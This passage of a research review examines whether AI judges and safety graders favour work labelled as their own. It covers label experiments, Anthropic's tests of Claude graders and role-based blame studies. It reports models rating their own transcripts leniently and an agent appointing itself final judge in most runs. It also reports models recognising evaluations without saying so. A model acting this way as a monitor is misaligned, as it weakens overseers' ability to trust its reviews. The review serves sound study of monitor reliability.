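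Six of the judges raised scores under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the scores of sets labeled as their own but didn't reliably lower the scores of sets labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5's scores under the "own" label matched its unlabeled scores, but it lowered them by 0.34 points when the prompt mentioned another model. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, and lowered them more under "another language model".

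Self-attribution bias is defined relative to work with no stated author. Measured that way, the bias on this task averages about 0.15 points, a third of the headline figure, and GPT-5.5 doesn't have it. Comparing only the two labels would have made GPT-5.5 look biased toward itself.

Only one of the two labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment mentions a language model, which may also affect the results. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two texts, and swapped the labels that described where each text came from. The judges tended to prefer texts labeled "human" to texts labeled "LLM", and on factual questions they preferred "expert" to "human". Some of the penalty in Chae and colleagues' experiment may therefore be a penalty for machine-made work in general. But the same judges preferred "LLM" to "unknown",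 so mentioning a language model doesn't always count against a text. An experimenter could check whether it explains some of the penalty by changing the first label to "your own selection, made by a language model".

### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on full-length text. Each of the ten models wrote nine research proposals, three on each of three topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style to hide signs of the author. The judges first scored the proposals without labels, from 1 to 10 on a review form. The researchers then paired 85 of the judges' own proposals with similarly rated ones from other models and applied true and false labels as before.

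The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points compared with the "other" label. Novelty rose by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206, while expected effectiveness showed no clear change. Feasibility fell by 0.116 points, so judges rated the same proposal as harder to carry out when it was labeled as their own. The true author again made no significant difference.

The fall in feasibility rules out the simplest explanation, that a judge rates everything about its own work a little higher. Reviewers often see a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, so a judge that rates a plan as more novel may also expect it to be harder to carry out. If something similar holds for code, a developer might get a less favorable answer by asking whether a patch will work than by asking how good it is. None of the label studies has tested this.

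### Labels that name a model

A model's name gives the judge information about reputation as well as authorship. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) used real names, and reputation seems to have outweighed everything else. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote short blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no labels, with true labels, and with two arrangements of false labels.

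Without labels, each model voted for its own post 45 to 50 percent of the time, where an even split would be 33 percent. True labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts from 47 to 60 percent but lowered Gemini's from 45 to 11 percent. Gemini's drop is the opposite of self-attribution bias. When Gemini's posts carried Claude's name, Gemini voted for them 51 percent of the time. Claude's name generally raised scores and Gemini's name lowered them, regardless of which model judged or wrote the post.

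Saraf and colleagues write that under false labels the judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own. Two of the figures they cite suggest the opposite. Gemini gave 51 percent of its votes to posts labeled "Claude", and Claude gave 54 percent of its votes to posts labeled "ChatGPT", but each judge had actually written those posts itself. The ratings of informativeness support their claim better, since they rose by 8 to 10 percentage points under a false "own" label. However, with only three models, all with strong reputations, the design can't separate a preference for a judge's own work from a preference for work by a reputable model.

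The experiment also shows that the form of the question changes the apparent size of a bias. False labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points but the ratings by no more than 12. A vote can magnify a small change in opinion because a slight shift is enough to change the winner when two posts are nearly equal. A slight shift can likewise change the decision to merge or reject a patch that is close to the threshold.

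Company names had almost no effect on grades in an experiment with code. According to *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 newsletter post, researchers gave 25 Python snippets of varying quality to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3. They randomly attributed each snippet to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude graded snippets labeled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally, while Codex graded those labeled "Codex" slightly higher. Both agents gave somewhat higher grades to code labeled as human-written, which fits the preference for human authors that Marioriyad and colleagues found in other models.

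Yet the same agents favored their own companies' models when they had to choose one. The researchers asked them to design systems for high-stakes judgments, such as certifying an election, and to appoint a model as the final judge. Claude Opus 4.6 appointed itself in 92 percent of runs when it worked inside Claude Code, even if the prompt recommended a competitor. Without Claude Code's built-in instructions, it did so in 7 percent. So an agent may grade a rival's code fairly and still appoint itself as the judge. A developer who asks a coding agent to set up a review process could end up with self-review they didn't choose.

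### Anthropic's test of its own graders

Anthropic uses Claude models to read and score records of how new Claude models behave before release. A grader that scored Claude models too leniently would make each new model look safer than it is, so Anthropic tests its models for this bias. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model, explains how.

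The grader, a Claude model, reads records of an AI agent at work and scores how safely the agent behaved, from 0 to 10. In some records the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributes each record either to Claude or to another frontier model, and bias is measured as the average score for records attributed to Claude minus the average for those attributed to the other model. The test has four variants, depending on whether the researchers remind the grader in the system prompt that it is Claude and whether they let it reason before scoring.

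In fact, a single model wrote all the records. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as a "Haiku-class" model that was not among the graders, so no grader could recognize its own work. But Haiku is the name of Anthropic's smallest models, so the author may have been a Claude model. If so, the "Claude" label was true of the model family and the other label was false. A grader that noticed typical Claude habits in a record might then doubt that another company's model had written it, which would reduce the measured bias.

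Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 measurably favored records labeled as Claude's, especially when reminded that they were Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that this model fell in between, with noticeable favoritism in three of the four variants. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero.

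Newer models have not improved steadily on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports no measurable bias for that model in any variant. It reports a small, statistically significant bias for Opus 4.7, which reached 0.4 points in one variant, more than the figure for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

Saraf and colleagues could not determine whether graders favored Claude's records because of Claude's good reputation or because the graders were Claude themselves. The effect of the reminder helps separate these explanations. If reputation were the only cause, telling the graders in the system prompt that they were Claude shouldn't change their scores. It did change them in the two 4.5 models, so at least part of their favoritism seems to depend on the grader's own identity.

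The test has no unlabeled records, so it can't show whether graders raised Claude's scores or lowered the other model's. Its averages also combine records of safe and unsafe behavior. Suppose a fifth of the records contained an unacceptable action, and a grader added a full point to those records when they were labeled as Claude's but scored the rest fairly. The average difference would be only 0.2 points, even though the grader would be much too lenient on the records that matter.

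### Putting the results on one scale

Khullar and colleagues placed insecure patches in the user's message. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or did not mention an author. Each model's average harmfulness ratings under these three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They concluded that explicit statements of authorship do not reliably produce self-attribution bias.

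To compare this with the other studies, divide each shift by the length of the scale:

share of scale = shift / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a length of 6, so a shift of 0.43 points is 7.2 percent of it.

| Study | Comparison | Shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | "Own" and "another language model" | 0.43 | 7.2% |
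| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | "Own" and no label | 0.15 | 2.4% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | "Own" and "other", overall score | 0.196 | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7, most biased variant | "Claude" and another frontier model | 0.4 | 4% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | "Claude" and another frontier model | under 0.2 | under 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure patches | Spread between different statements of authorship | typically up to 0.5 | up to 5% |
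| Saraf and colleagues, blog posts | Largest change in a rating under false names | up to 1.2 | up to 12% |

The half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible could be larger, as a share of the scale, than the shift that Chae and colleagues report as a bias on research proposals. In Chae and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the two labels is 0.30 points, or 5 percent of the scale. Anthropic's own test of that model found up to 4 percent, which is close given how different the tasks are.

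The studies reached different conclusions partly because they had different standards for what counts as large. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of a label with the much bigger effect of moving a patch into the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues tested whether the label's effect differed from zero, and they had thousands of ratings, so they could detect quite a small shift.

The comparison is only rough. Khullar and colleagues' half-point is a typical upper limit on the differences between prompts, and it doesn't mean that models were more lenient when told the patch was theirs. Expressing a shift as a share of the scale also ignores how much of the scale a judge uses. For dimensionality, the score that moved most in the story experiment, the standard deviation was about 1.6 points, so the shift of 0.57 points, or 9.5 percent of the scale, was about a third of a standard deviation.

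Even a small shift in ratings can matter to a developer. The hypothetical monitor from the discussion of thresholds lets through 2.3 percent of broken patches. If the words "you wrote this" raised its ratings by 0.2 points, it would let through 3.1 percent. With a 0.5-point increase, it would let through 4.8 percent, about twice the original rate.

It is unknown whether labels do this to broken patches in particular. Sets of story ingredients have no right answers, and every patch in Khullar and colleagues' test of explicit labels was insecure, so neither experiment can show whether a label lowers the AUROC, as the own-turn formats did on real bugs.

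### Whether the judge accepts the label

Label experiments measure how a judge responds to a statement, and the judge may not accept it. Anyone can type "you wrote this", and nothing else in the conversation shows the model producing the work. Suppose a judge accepts the label in a fraction *p* of cases, and its rating then shifts by *d* points. If it ignores the label in all other cases, the experiment will find an average shift of

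*p* × *d*.

An average shift of 0.2 points could come from a judge that always believes the authorship label and shifts its score by 0.2, or from one that believes it a fifth of the time and shifts by a full point when it does. The second judge would be far more lenient than the first in a conversation where it had no reason to doubt that the work was its own.

Chae and colleagues' design allows a partial check of whether judges saw through the false labels. If they had, the true labels should have moved scores more than the false ones, but the estimated difference was −0.01, which gives no sign of this. However, a set of ready-made sentences contains little evidence of who picked it. A patch or an essay contains more evidence of who wrote it, so a false label on one might be easier to reject. Saraf and colleagues' results suggest that models often don't reject such labels, since false names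 changed their votes on complete blog posts.

A judge's explanation won't show whether the judge used the label. Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges for a reason with every verdict. Labels naming a text's source changed some verdicts, but the share of reasons that mentioned them rarely exceeded 2 percent. Labels giving a text's year had larger effects. When Claude 3 Haiku chose between two pieces of creative writing, swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often it picked the first piece by 71 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned the date.

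Naming the author may also make the prompt look like a test for favoritism, because the model doesn't need that information to score a record's safety. The model could respond by treating both authors alike, or even by being harsher on its own work. The experiment would then find no bias or a reversed one, even if the same model is lenient toward its own work in ordinary use.

The concern that a model may recognize the test is strongest for the newest models. The system card that reports no bias in Opus 4.8 also reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded and shows hints of recognizing when it is being evaluated, although Anthropic found only modest effects on behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds that Mythos 5 does not always state such awareness, so a grader's written reasoning may not show that it has recognized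 the test. A model has less reason to suspect a test when a developer asks a follow-up question in a coding session, because developers normally ask about work the model has just done.

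## Experiments that assign the role of actor or reviewer

Role experiments test whether a model explains the same failure differently depending on whether the prompt casts it as the agent that acted or as the reviewer. For example, if a script times out, the model may attribute the failure to a slow server when cast as the script's author, but to the code when cast as its reviewer. A developer needs to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different fix.

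Psychologists call this pattern in people the actor-observer asymmetry. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1972 that people explain their own behavior by their circumstances and other people's by their character. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who had to wait blames the driver's laziness. When Bertram Malle pooled the published studies in 2006, the average effect was close to zero, and correcting for possible publication bias removed it entirely, although textbooks had long presented the asymmetry as well established. The asymmetry did hold for negative events, but it reversed for positive ones. The human evidence therefore gives some reason to look for it in failures, though little reason to expect it everywhere.

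### One failure, two roles

Li and colleagues tested six models on 200 traces, which are written records of interactions that went wrong. In half of them, a person gives an agent a request, and in the other half, a planning agent directs an agent that carries out the work. GPT-5.1 wrote the traces to be deliberately ambiguous. In the human-agent traces, for example, the agent politely does what the request literally says but misses what the user meant.

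In one coding trace, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file, mentioning dead imports and unused functions. The second agent removes 12 lines and reports that it is done. The request was vague about what to keep, but the second agent could have asked. Li and colleagues told the model in the actor role that it was the second agent and that the history was "performed by YOU", and told the model in the reviewer role that "ANOTHER agent" had done the work. In both roles, the model had to blame either the agent (an internal cause) or the circumstances (an external cause).

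In the standard asymmetry, the model blames circumstances when it is the actor and blames the agent when it is the reviewer. The reversed asymmetry is the opposite. The table gives the number of traces out of 100 that showed each pattern.

| Model | Human-agent, standard | Human-agent, reversed | Agent-agent, standard | Agent-agent, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
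| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

### Why the direction matters more than the number of changes

The study's main result is the flip rate, the sum of the two patterns, which exceeds 20 percent for most models. This number is hard to interpret on its own because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so some flips would probably occur even if the role stayed the same. A model that gave either verdict at random with equal probability would flip on half of the traces without any bias. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how many flips occur without a change of role.

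As with the reversals in the email simulation, noise should produce changes in both directions about equally often, so the difference between the two columns is more informative. It also has a simple meaning. As the reviewer, a model blames the agent in every trace where it does so in both roles, plus those with the standard asymmetry. As the actor, it blames the agent in every trace where it does so in both roles, plus those with the reversed asymmetry. Subtracting one from the other gives

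blame as reviewer − blame as actor = standard − reversed.

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 65 of the agent-agent traces as the reviewer and in 45 as the actor, a shift of 20 points. Its verdict changed on 26 traces, and those changes split 23 to 3. If each change had been a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 11,000 tries. For DeepSeek-V3.2's split of 31 to 8, the chance is about 3 in 10,000. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for either result.

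The flip rate can also rank models' bias in the wrong order. GPT-5 changed its verdict on more agent-agent traces than GPT-5.1 did (33 versus 26), but its net shift of 13 points was smaller than GPT-5.1's because ten of its changes went in the opposite direction from the rest.

Li and colleagues take GPT-5.1's low figure on the human-agent traces as a sign that more capable models have a milder form of the bias, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles on 94 of those 100 traces, which left little room for the role to change its verdict. The other six verdicts did change, splitting 5 to 1, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. On the agent-agent traces, where its verdicts were more evenly divided, GPT-5.1 showed the standard asymmetry exactly as often as GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.1 had also written the traces, and may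 have kept to its own idea of who was at fault.

### A role is more than a statement of authorship

The two prompts differ both in who acted and in the job they give the model. A reviewer is supposed to find faults, so a model given that job may look harder for the agent's mistakes, whoever the agent was. The difference in jobs is explicit for the human-agent traces, where Li and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to write a "helpful assistant" prompt for the actor and a quality-reviewer prompt for the observer. Casting the model as a reviewer both times and changing only whose work it reviews would separate the two influences. Li and colleagues did not do this, so some or all of the 20-point shift could come from the job.

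Other experiments suggest that a change of task can change a model's standards even when nobody assigns it a role. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated whether a man or a woman at a hospital was more likely to be the doctor, and used base rates much as people do. When the models were asked to judge the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person. One plausible reason is that the first task calls for statistics, while the second brings in social norms about stereotyping.

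Expecting wrongdoing can make a model judge work more harshly even when it knows the work is its own. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes a chess game played by a team of agents under a condition called "Suspicious". One agent noticed errors in its own earlier analysis and concluded that it must have been the imposter, although the team had none. This evidence comes from a single game.

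The role experiment also has no neutral condition, in which the model reads the trace without a role, so it can't show whether the actor prompt makes a model lenient or the reviewer prompt makes it harsh. That matters because, in the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, most of the gap came from lower scores for other models' work. And since the traces have no right answer, a developer who switched every review to an outside-auditor prompt might get reviews that blame the actor unfairly instead of excusing it.

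### Agents that took part in the outcome

Apart from GPT-5.1, which wrote the traces, the models in this experiment had no evidence beyond the prompt that they had done anything. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shared responsibility for a real result, at least within a game. Pairs of agents running Llama 3.3 70B chose how far to go along a path where richer spots carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. After each round, each agent rated its own share of the credit for a harvest, or of the blame for an attack, from 0 to 1.

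On average, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, only 3 percent of the scale. The gap was 0.081 among 764 people who played the same game. The agents favored themselves slightly, as the actor-observer results would suggest, but the experiment compared agents' views of their own successes and failures, with no outside reviewer. It also covered only one model, with prompts that gave the agents different attitudes to risk.

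A stronger test would use failures whose cause the experimenter knows. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, planted a defect at a known step of a simulated supply chain, where six agents handled everything from raw materials to the shop. Each agent could report a problem and name the step where it suspected the problem began. At first, the agents seemed to be excusing themselves. When each step belonged to a different company, agents running GPT-4.1 mini named the right step in 37.2 percent of cases if the defect came from another company, but only 6.1 percent if it came from their own.

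The difference disappeared once Arslan accounted for each agent's distance from the defect. An agent at the step where the defect enters sees it in the material that arrives, so it naturally blames an earlier step. Accuracy depended just as strongly on position when one company ran the whole chain and no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step past the defect, accuracy ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent depending on where the defect had entered.

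An agent and its reviewer often have different information, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence of bias. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model the same trace in both roles.

### Training a model to argue both sides

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the asymmetry through training, which required failures whose cause could be checked. They took questions from FinQA, which involves calculations based on financial reports, and Spider, which involves turning questions into database queries. One stage of their system retrieves evidence, and a model then answers from it. They labeled a failure external if necessary evidence was missing and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong, with a third label for correct answers. The rule is clear but lenient, because it counts a failure as external even when the model answered confidently and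 should have said that something was missing.

For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote two worked arguments, one starting as a defensive executor and the other as a critical reviewer. Each argument has three steps:

1. The thesis is the reaction that fits the role, such as a complaint that the retrieved evidence is incomplete.
2. The antithesis checks that reaction against the evidence.
3. The synthesis settles on a cause and an action: search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

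Both arguments had to end with the same, correct label. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate these arguments. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is

*R* = 1 × format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer.

They call the resulting model ReTAS. The table compares it with versions of Qwen3-4B that only received different prompts. All figures are percentages.

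| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA, correct cause | FinQA, standard asymmetry | Spider, correct cause | Spider, standard asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 51.2 | n/a | 33.0 | n/a |
| Two views | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
| ReTAS | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |

The improvement on FinQA is large, but the one on Spider is harder to judge because 65 percent of the Spider test questions are labeled "correct". If the accuracy figure counts every question equally, a model that always answered "correct" would be more accurate on Spider than ReTAS. ReTAS still changed its verdict depending on its role on 21.9 percent of Spider questions. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 25 percent, and its rate of standard asymmetry, 10.4 percent, was almost the same as that of ReTAS.

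The asymmetry in the "two views" row may be partly due to the prompts, which cast the model as a *defensive* executor or a *critical* observer. A model that blames circumstances when cast as the executor is doing what its prompt suggests. The prompts for the ambiguous traces are less leading, which makes them a better test of what ReTAS learned. After training on FinQA alone, the model showed the standard asymmetry on 11 of the 100 agent-agent traces, down from 29 for the original Qwen3-4B. It became more consistent on failures unlike those in its training, but these traces have no right answer, so it is unclear whether its verdicts became fairer.

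The reward for naming the correct cause seems to have been essential. Without it, the asymmetry was 16.8 percent on FinQA and 27.2 percent on Spider, higher than the 12.4 and 10.6 percent in a version that skipped reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for getting the task right did not teach it to explain failures consistently and may have made its explanations less consistent.

### Asking for a second view

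A developer who can't retrain a model might instead ask it to consider both perspectives, though this doesn't give the model a method for deciding which one the evidence supports. Li and colleagues tried this with four models on both tasks. Compared with using a single perspective, the share of correctly identified causes rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in three, with changes from −1.2 to +7.9 percentage points. The final answers improved every time, but by no more than 3.5 points. In a simulated negotiation, discussion with a reviewer lowered a seller agent's total profit from $157 to $135, while reflecting alone raised it to $164.

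Pooling the judgments of several agents that took part in the work has given better results. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a team separately reviewed the session, including its own conduct, and then voted privately on what had caused the failure. In a trading simulation with twelve agents and planted faults, teams running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the cause in 85.3 percent of cases, while a single outside evaluator running the same model did so in 53.9 percent. Voting used about 14 times as many tokens as the single evaluator. The results don't show that agents judge themselves fairly, because the other eleven agents can outvote one that excuses its own mistake.

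## Experiments on a model's own earlier answers and errors

Most failures in the role experiments had no settled cause, so nobody could say which verdict was mistaken. Researchers have used quiz questions and arithmetic, which have right answers, to test whether a model sticks to an answer because it gave that answer, and whether it corrects a mistake in its own output.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

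Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose the latitude of a city, for example between 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then let the model choose again. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer in its earlier turn, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer.

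Researchers can't run this experiment with people, who remember what they chose even if the written answer is hidden. For a model, replacing the answer with "xx" removes every record of the first choice. The researchers could also measure how confident the model was in that choice without leaving it any memory of the measurement.

The second prompt also includes advice attributed to "another LLM", which didn't exist. The advice agrees with the first answer, contradicts it or is masked, and the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50 to 100 percent. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

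Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible, Gemma changed it only if the advice contradicted it, and did so in 39.2 percent of those cases. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma changed it in 85.0 percent of the cases where the advice contradicted it. The averages imply that when the advice was masked, Gemma still changed about 12 percent of its hidden answers, because of random sampling and the different wording of the second prompt, but none of its visible ones.

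The researchers measured confidence from the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits:

confidence in option *i* = exp(*xᵢ* / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ* / τ)

Here *xᵢ* is the logit for option *i*, and τ is a constant that scales the logits. The researchers set τ to 3.3 so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

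An ideal reasoner would gain no confidence from seeing its own answer, because it still has the knowledge that produced it. This argument works for a quick factual question but is weaker for a coding agent that wrote a patch and whose earlier reasoning was then discarded by the software running it. The patch may rest on a long investigation that is no longer in the context, so some extra trust in it could be reasonable.

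The measure also differs from the ratings in words or numbers that a monitor usually gives. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence follows the model's readiness to commit to it. A shift of 0.21 in token probability therefore need not mean the same shift in stated confidence.

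### Whose answer it is

A model might keep a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers, so it was using the question and not just copying.

Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the network. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The bias remained. The model changed its earlier answer 33.2 percent of the time when that answer was hidden and 17.2 percent of the time when it was visible.

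The most informative control attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The tested model then changed the answer in 31.3 percent of cases when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible. The difference was not significant, so the bias had disappeared. If the bias were a general pull toward any visible answer, it would have remained.

This effect of stated authorship is much larger than the one found in the label experiments. One reason may be that the main experiment attributed the answer to the model both implicitly, by placing it in the model's own turn, and explicitly, by calling it "your original answer" in the prompt. The control doesn't show how much each cue contributed.

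The control result is also odd. A matching answer from another competent model is evidence for Gemma's own answer, so it should have made Gemma slightly more likely to keep that answer. Gemma seems to have given it no weight, although it gave far too much weight to the fictitious adviser's disagreement.

### Too much weight on disagreement

Bayes' rule determines how far confidence should fall after a contradiction. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p* and the adviser's accuracy is *q*, its new confidence should be

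*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7. After disagreement, confidence should fall to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should under the rule. In this example, that would take confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch. Agreement changed confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount.

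The formula also implies that a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, but Gemma switched at much higher confidence. With its first answer hidden and an adviser that was 60 percent accurate, Gemma was more likely than not to switch unless its confidence was above 0.92. With an adviser that was 50 percent accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, the cutoff was 0.77.

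Showing the first answer didn't remove this oversensitivity. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, contradiction still had twice the proper effect. GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice. Both GPT-4o and o1-preview held on to visible answers, though the researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence.

If coding agents behave similarly, an agent that defends its patch when the developer asks "Should we merge this?" may abandon it as soon as the developer says another reviewer objects. The retraction would be poor evidence that the agent had found a fault in the patch.

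### Effects on other questions

An earlier answer can also affect what a model says about something else. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" in a model's turn as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. The size of the effect is

log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No".

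Across 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open-weight models, the first answer shifted the second, either in the same direction or the opposite one depending on the questions. Removing one specific direction from the internal activations left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it.

This comparison shows that the content of an earlier answer matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because both answers are in the model's turn. It also suggests a risk for a monitor that rates several related actions in one conversation, since an early approval could influence later ratings.

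### The same error in two places

A model that keeps a wrong answer may be unable to recognize the mistake, or it may never check. The independent researcher Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these possibilities. The test puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as with the inserted "1 + 1 = 3". If the model corrects the user's version, it has the necessary knowledge. The measure is

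blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If the model never corrects the user's version, the blind spot counts as zero.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for 14 open-weight models that don't produce extended reasoning before they answer.

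| Where the error comes from | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School math with an inserted mistake | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder math with a mistake some model really made | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent and also appeared in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7 percent of the trivial questions right when the user had made the mistake, but only 42.7 percent when the mistake was in its own turn.

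The blind spot is a ratio, so it can look large even when a model corrects few errors from either source. On the harder math problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered from 38 percent of the user's errors and 8 percent of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 79 percent.

The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new turn, where it would naturally respond to what the user said, whereas after an error in its own turn it continues without anyone having asked it to check anything. Because the design can't vary the attribution and position of the error separately, Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role.

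The experiment by Satla and Nagaraj, which changed only the line naming the author, suggests that the label has little effect. Models rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own rather than another model's. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 model versions in the matched comparison corrected every one under both labels, so those errors were evidently too easy to reveal a difference. On public reasoning questions, where models did miss some errors, 18 versions reached the right answer equally often under the two labels, to within about 1.5 percentage points. A model that has to make a final choice seems able to overrule an answer even when told it wrote that answer.

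### The effect of "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words gives the model any information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the errors they had left alone.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had small blind spots. Some had negative ones, meaning that they did better when the error was in their own turn. Some also produce "Wait" without having it added for them, and QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait," in 72.5 percent of the school math cases. Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning. After an error in its own turn, its average accuracy was 89.4 percent with reasoning and 4.5 percent without. Adding "Wait" without turning on reasoning raised it to 79.3 percent.

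However, every item in the test contains an error, so a word that makes a model more likely to revise its answer can only help. The results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Gemma's response to worthless advice suggests that this could be a problem.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets of example conversations, the median response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets built from reasoning models' output, the median response contains 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections cut its blind spot by 76 percent. The blind spot is measured relative to how well the model corrects the user's errors, and part of the drop came from the retrained model becoming somewhat worse at that. Most of the drop came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors. On school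 math, accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose from 2 to 36 percent.

Tsui also left the text unchanged and shifted Llama's activations toward the pattern they have when the error is the user's. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 2 to 31 percent. The word "Wait" hardly moves the activations in that direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

### Errors the model really made

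The errors in the table are off-policy, since the tested models didn't make them. The same comparison fails for on-policy errors, which a model made itself. Researchers collect these by selecting answers that the model got wrong and left wrong. The model's accuracy in its own turn is then zero by construction, so the formula gives a blind spot of 100 percent for any model that corrects even one of the errors when the user presents it.

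Tsui instead counted how many of these errors a model corrected when they appeared in the user's message, and found between 4.3 and 10.8 percent across three small models and two collections of errors. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But some of these corrections may be lucky second attempts. Gemma changed about 12 percent of its answers between two prompts with no new information, and a few such changes will turn a wrong answer into a right one.

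Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65 percent of the inserted school math errors when they came from the user, but from only 4 to 11 percent of its own errors. An inserted mistake is often one the model would never have made, whereas its own mistakes tend to come from gaps in its knowledge. The 64.5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many real errors a developer could recover by changing where they appear.

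### Correcting without outside feedback

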